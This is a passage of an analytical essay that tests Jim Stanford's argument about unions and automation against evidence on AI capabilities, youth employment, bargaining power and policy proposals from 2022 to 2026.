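Differences between countries could have other causes. Several weakly unionised countries are in eastern Europe, which competes with western Europe for manufacturing. If a carmaker moved a plant from Sweden to Slovakia for cheaper labour, young Swedes would lose openings and young Slovaks would gain them, whatever the unions had done about robots. But evidence from within the United States is similar. Huetsch, who compared local labour markets since 1980, found that unionisation among workers exposed to automation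 was associated with larger losses of pay and employment for the young relative to the old. *Unions and Automation Risk*, a study of individual establishments, found that automation can lead to more hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancelled this effect.

Haapanala and colleagues cite the earlier German study in support of their findings, although its estimates for new entrants are in the opposite direction. Those estimates are too imprecise to outweigh the other evidence. Worker representation seems to change how automation affects existing staff, but it is much less clear that it helps people looking for their first job, and it may well hurt them. That is awkward for Stanford, because notice, retraining and job protection are all designed for people who already have jobs.

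### Stanford's policy agenda

Some of Stanford's policies would reach workers outside existing agreements. He wants labour-law reforms that support collective bargaining, especially in the private sector. The Centre for Future Work reported in 2021 that only one private-sector worker in six had a collective agreement, and workers without one can't benefit directly from a technology clause. If agreements covered most firms in an industry, a firm that shared its gains with workers would also be at less of a disadvantage against rivals that kept theirs.

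Stanford also asks governments to consider laws that promote regular discussion of technology inside firms. He wants unions to build "early warning" systems so that they can start bargaining before new equipment arrives. CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026) proposes a stronger duty, under which employers would have to inform and consult workers before introducing any AI system and negotiate over the harm that technological change causes. Harvard's memo shows that an employer can agree to discuss AI without giving up any control over it. German employers had to take works councils seriously partly because the councils could delay dismissals.

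Stanford would also require firms that receive public subsidies for innovation to negotiate technological change with their workers. CUPE would go further and forbid organisations that get public money for AI from cutting jobs. A firm that expected to need fewer staff might turn the money down, which would be a poor result in a country where business investment is already weak. A duty to negotiate seems less likely to deter firms.

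Stanford argues that engineers solve the problems of whoever pays them, which supports the case for public research. A government could pay for tools that make a job safer or less tiring even if no employer would profit from them. CUPE similarly wants Canada to prioritise research that helps workers do their jobs over research that replaces them. But governments also have wage bills, and a finance ministry may want to replace staff with machines as much as a supermarket chain does. Public investment in care, energy and transit would help more directly, by creating jobs for people other employers no longer need.

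Of the policies Stanford proposes, full employment does the most for newcomers to the workforce. When higher public spending or lower interest rates make firms compete for workers, someone leaving school benefits without belonging to a union. But a government can't simply choose an unemployment rate, because the central bank will usually raise interest rates if it thinks low unemployment is pushing up inflation. Even with more demand for workers, a displaced transcriber would still need time to train as an electrician.

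Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people, and a 25% rise in output per hour would pay for a 32-hour week at full pay. But Canada's output per hour has grown by only 0.8% a year since 2000. At that rate, a 25% rise would take 28 years, and workers would have to go without any real pay rise in the meantime. Their week would be about 19 minutes shorter after the first year. Stanford's hopes for shorter hours therefore depend on faster investment in technology, which he also wants.

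### Training, and designing AI for workers

Governments often prefer to deal with displacement through training. Canada is setting up six "Workforce Alliances", in which unions can take part, and has launched a separate C$6 billion programme for the skilled trades. In *Workforce Alliances an Opportunity for Canadian Unions to Shape Future Industrial Strategies*, Stanford (2026) welcomes the alliances but complains that too many earlier programmes served only employers' need for labour. He wants unions to use the alliances to influence industrial policy and to link public investment to better labour standards.

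His doubts about training alone are reasonable. If 100 people apply for 80 jobs, training may change who gets them, but 20 people will still be out of work unless the new skills lead firms to create more jobs. Training works better when workers have a job to move into, as did many of the German workers who took on new tasks at the same plant. It is also hard to rely on employers to provide training. CUPE told the Senate committee that Canadian employers spend only C$240 per employee a year on training, and that 36% of workers report any AI training from their employer.

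*Building pro-worker AI* (2026), from the US economic policy group the Hamilton Project, focuses on which technologies developers build. It calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Tools that create new tasks for people always meet this definition, and tools that automate existing tasks never do. Tools that make workers better at their current tasks, improve existing machines, or let people do work that used to need another profession's expertise may or may not meet it. For example, an AI system that helped nurses make diagnoses could make nurses' skills more valuable and doctors' skills less valuable.

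Stanford would question the verdict on automation. A machine that takes over a dull task makes the skill of doing it less valuable, but workers may be very glad to have it if they get a shorter week at full pay. The definition leaves out who receives the gains, which is his main subject. A tool's category can also depend on the employer. A program that drafts letters might let a clerk handle harder cases, or let the office employ half as many clerks.

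The policies also conflict somewhat. The Hamilton Project thinks the tax code favours equipment and software over hiring and training, and would bring the taxes on them closer together. Unless the government did this by cutting taxes on labour, machinery would become more expensive, and Stanford thinks Canadian firms already buy too little of it. The proposal to loosen professional licensing would help the nurses in the example, but a union of the people who now do the work would probably resist it.

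The two agendas overlap, since "worker voice" is one of the Hamilton Project's nine policies and both would use public money to influence technology. The Hamilton Project focuses more on how technology is developed before employers buy it. A call-centre union can bargain over how its employer uses a chatbot, but it has almost no influence over the company that develops the chatbot. Research grants and competitive prizes could give that company a reason to build tools that make call-centre workers better at their jobs.

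## What the evidence on AI since 2022 means for his position

Stanford worked out most of his argument before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and office workers gained software that could write, code and answer customers' questions. He turned to AI in *Your Job is at Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary for the Toronto Star. He claims there that few algorithms can do the tasks people do, that AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, and that the boom in AI investment is a bubble whose collapse will cause a recession.

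In the commentary, Stanford reassures workers that AI can't do much, and he does not mention unions, labour law or bargaining power. It is odd for him to rely on this argument when he thinks technology doesn't decide what happens to workers, because the argument fails if AI improves. THECIS, a Canadian innovation group, republished the commentary on its blog in March 2026. Stanford's posts for the Centre for Future Work from September to mid-November 2026 dealt with tariffs, interest rates and public services, not AI.

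### Can AI do the work people do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

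A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are largely software problems with answers that can be checked, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for three working days. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which needs more judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

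The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%. But none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the main findings.

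Stanford's claim about tasks is wrong for many tasks done on a computer, and it was already doubtful when he made it. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford University (no connection to Jim Stanford), cites a study of a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices. His claim holds up better for physical work. Neither METR nor Epoch tested whether AI could do physical tasks such as lifting a patient or wiring a house.

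AI can also reduce the need for staff even if it can't do any whole job to the required standard. Suppose ten analysts each take ten hours to write a report, and AI produces drafts that each take an analyst four hours to correct. Four analysts could then produce as many reports as the ten did. Whether the employer still needs all ten depends on how many more reports it can sell.

### Is AI creating more jobs than it destroys?

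In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) used Statistics Canada's monthly labour survey to look for signs that AI was displacing workers. They sorted occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much AI could do or change their tasks, and by whether AI seemed more likely to help workers or replace them. The group most at risk of replacement includes data entry clerks, accountants and software engineers. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment in this group grew by about 10% for men and 5% for women. Neither figure differed significantly from growth in other jobs.

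Younger Canadians did worse. The number of employees aged 15 to 29 rose by about 5%, while the population of that age grew by 9%, so employment per young person fell by nearly 4%. The equivalent fall for people aged 30 to 49 was about 1%. But young workers also fell behind in jobs with little AI exposure, which suggests AI was not the main cause. Coding may be an exception, since the number of coders under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew.

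Few Canadian firms say that AI has led them to cut staff. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12% of businesses used AI in 2024–25 and that about 6% of those had reduced employment because of it, or about 0.7% of all businesses. Wyonch's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 19%, and 89.4% of those that adopted it in 2025 reported no related change in employment. Carmichael's *If an AI jobs apocalypse is coming, we're not seeing it* (2026) notes that employment in professional, scientific and technical services had grown by 6.8% since March 2023, compared with 4.5% for all jobs. Surveys of businesses would miss some losses, however, such as when a translation agency that never adopted AI closes because its clients now use it.

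The best-known evidence of harm comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of workers by age and occupation. They found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the gap had reached 19%. Employment of that age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest, which left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace (89/110 ≈ 0.81).

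Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer of these young people, and some probably found other work, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten would-be programmers become electricians instead. The exposed occupations now have 90 young workers and the others 110, a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work.

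Critics have proposed several other causes. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, blames higher interest rates, though his employer has an interest in the answer. SIEPR's review gives his explanation some support. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, and two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between then and ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made it harder to train beginners, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

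Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after they excluded technology firms and controlled for interest rates and remote work. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were largest where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. With the added controls, the fall becomes notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. This makes AI a more plausible cause, because the models of 2022 could do much less. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

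Brynjolfsson agrees with Jim Stanford that AI has not caused widespread job losses. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," he said in August, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). SIEPR found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

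Stanford, however, said AI was "without doubt" creating more jobs than it destroyed, and the absence of visible job losses doesn't show a net gain. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) mentions an estimate by The Economist that AI has created a million American jobs. If many of those are in building and supplying data centres, they depend on the investment boom that Stanford expects to collapse. The 16 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), were as a group less sure than he is. Half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

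### Has the AI bubble burst?

Stanford warns that AI companies' shares are in a bubble, with prices that have no real economic foundation, and that the damage will spread when they fall. Technology companies would stop building data centres, and rich Americans, whose spending has risen with their portfolios, would cut back. This would cause a recession in the US and a milder downturn in Canada. He is "completely certain" of the crash but gives no date, so a year without one wouldn't prove him wrong.

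AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, as Stanford would have expected. But he also warns of wider economic damage, comparing the boom to the dot-com bubble, whose collapse in 2001 brought a short recession in the US and ruined much of Canada's technology sector. Falling share prices alone don't confirm that warning, because prices can recover before companies cancel data centres or households cut their spending.

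It is too early to say whether a recession will follow, because output figures for the last quarter of 2026 won't appear until the new year. Debt will probably affect how far any damage spreads. When AI shares fall, everyone who holds them is poorer, but those who borrowed to buy them may also have to sell other assets to repay their loans, which pushes down the prices of those assets too. Stanford says investors have borrowed in this way.

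Canada will be a poor place to test the prediction. In September, Stanford told a Senate committee that the country had avoided recession. A month later, when the Bank of Canada raised interest rates, he called the economy "already staggering" from the trade war with the US and other shocks. If unemployment rises in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from a fall in AI shares.

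A crash also wouldn't show that AI is useless. The Australian economist John Quiggin expects an "apocalypse" in the stock market sooner than one in the jobs market, which is close to Stanford's view. But in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (2026), he suggests that AI may become like email, which many people depend on but few companies profit from. Competition would then have made AI cheap, so investors would lose money and employers would have more reason to use AI in place of staff. Workers could face a recession and automation at the same time.

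### Technology as a source of bargaining power

The main objection to Stanford's thesis is that technology itself changes bargaining power. If power depends on what each side can do without a deal, then software that gives an employer an alternative to its staff weakens the workers' position, regardless of union law.

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, included the threat of automation in a model of the US economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). In their model, a firm that can't fill a job may automate it instead. This option strengthens the firm's position when it negotiates pay, which holds wages down even in jobs that people keep.

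A much simpler calculation shows how. Suppose a worker could expect $20 an hour elsewhere, software could do the same work for $40 an hour, and the worker and employer agree on the midpoint, $30. If the software's cost falls to $26, the wage falls to $23, though the employer has automated nothing. If the software's cost falls below $20, no wage suits both worker and employer, and the job disappears.

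Leduc and Liu also found that the threat is stronger in booms, when firms have more to gain from automating, and that this limits how far wages rise. This is a problem for Stanford because he relies on full employment to raise pay. In the simple example, a better job market might lift the worker's alternative from $20 to $24 and the wage from $23 to $25. But the employer will never pay more than $26, the cost of the software. Full employment still helps someone who loses the job, since the next one pays $24 instead of $20.

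Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, thinks something like this is already happening. iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power* (2026) reported his remarks in October, and WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reports that he expects wider use of AI to weaken the position of workers in European firms. Lane's opinion matters because central banks watch wages closely, but the direct evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US firms had adjusted mainly through hiring, with little change in base pay. Wyonch cites British research in which the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks fell by 12% between 2017 and 2024, though that period began well before ChatGPT.

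A threat can also work when the software isn't good enough, if workers believe it is. Qantas announced in November 2026 that it would move 850 Australian jobs to India and said AI would eventually replace them. Quiggin considers this ordinary offshoring, and asks why the airline would set up a new operation overseas if it could soon automate the work. If he is right, talk of AI made a familiar cost-cutting decision look inevitable. Stanford's scepticism about AI could therefore help a union negotiator, as long as it is accurate.

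### What would a strike be worth?

Strikes give unions power because they cost employers money. Suppose an insurance claims office earns $200,000 a week, pays its staff $80,000 and has $60,000 of other costs that continue during a strike. Its normal profit is $60,000 a week. While its staff are on strike, it can run AI software for $10,000 a week.

| Share of claims the software can handle | Weekly profit during a strike | What the strike costs the employer per week |
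|---|---|---|
| None (no software) | −$60,000 | $120,000 |
| Half | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 80% | $90,000 | Nothing: it makes $30,000 more than usual |

Once the software can handle more than 65% of claims, the employer makes more money with its staff on strike than at work. It would then have a reason to dismiss them even without a strike. Only a law or a contract would protect their jobs, and the union would have little leverage left to keep that protection when the contract expired.

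The table assumes that software able to do 80% of the work can process 80% of the claims, which is often wrong. If a person has to approve every claim, the office can't pay any of them while the approvers are on strike, even if the software does everything else. A small group of workers with an essential task could then have more power than the whole staff had before. There is a hint of this in the payroll data, where employment has grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. But the approvers' power doesn't help the clerks whose work the software took over, and it lasts only until software can approve claims too.

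Stanford could make a better reply, though he doesn't in his commentary, which is that workers can vote as well as withhold their labour. Even if strikes no longer work, a government can tax the profits from AI, pay for care and construction jobs, and require employers to share gains. This reply keeps the core of his argument, since the outcome would still depend on policy, but it changes the rest a good deal, because collective bargaining would matter less and taxes and public spending more.

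The weakness of this reply is that unions' political influence has rested partly on their ability to disrupt production. If they lose that ability, the owners of AI may find it easier to get the laws they want. The British think tank IPPR wants progressives to rebuild worker power now so that the gains from AI are broadly shared. A union that can still stop production can demand permanent legal rights, which it may not be able to do later.

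### The economists who want to act now

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a short statement with Brynjolfsson among its four organisers. The statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It says large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards are both possible, and calls for institutions to "steer" AI so that it complements people.

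Stanford and the signatories agree that technology doesn't determine the outcome. One of the organisers, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined". But the statement is addressed to economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and it doesn't mention unions or bargaining power. Bivens and Zipperer are closer to Stanford here, because they argue that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

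They differ most on the scale and speed of change. Stanford expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. Anton Korinek, another organiser, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Stanford might suspect hype, especially as Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the signatories included executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the signatories also included Daron Acemoglu, who accuses the industry of an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work".

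In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. This objection applies more to choosing which AI systems companies should build than to Stanford's proposals. A duty to give notice and negotiate doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do, because employers and workers can respond to each system as it arrives.

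But they have to respond in time. Australia took two and a half years after a new law to set a minimum rate for delivery riders. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would double ten times during a three-year collective agreement, roughly a thousandfold increase. That pace may not last, and longer tasks in software tests don't translate directly into lost jobs. Even so, a union can't know which of its members' tasks AI will be able to do by the end of a three-year agreement, so it would need the right to reopen the agreement when the technology changes.
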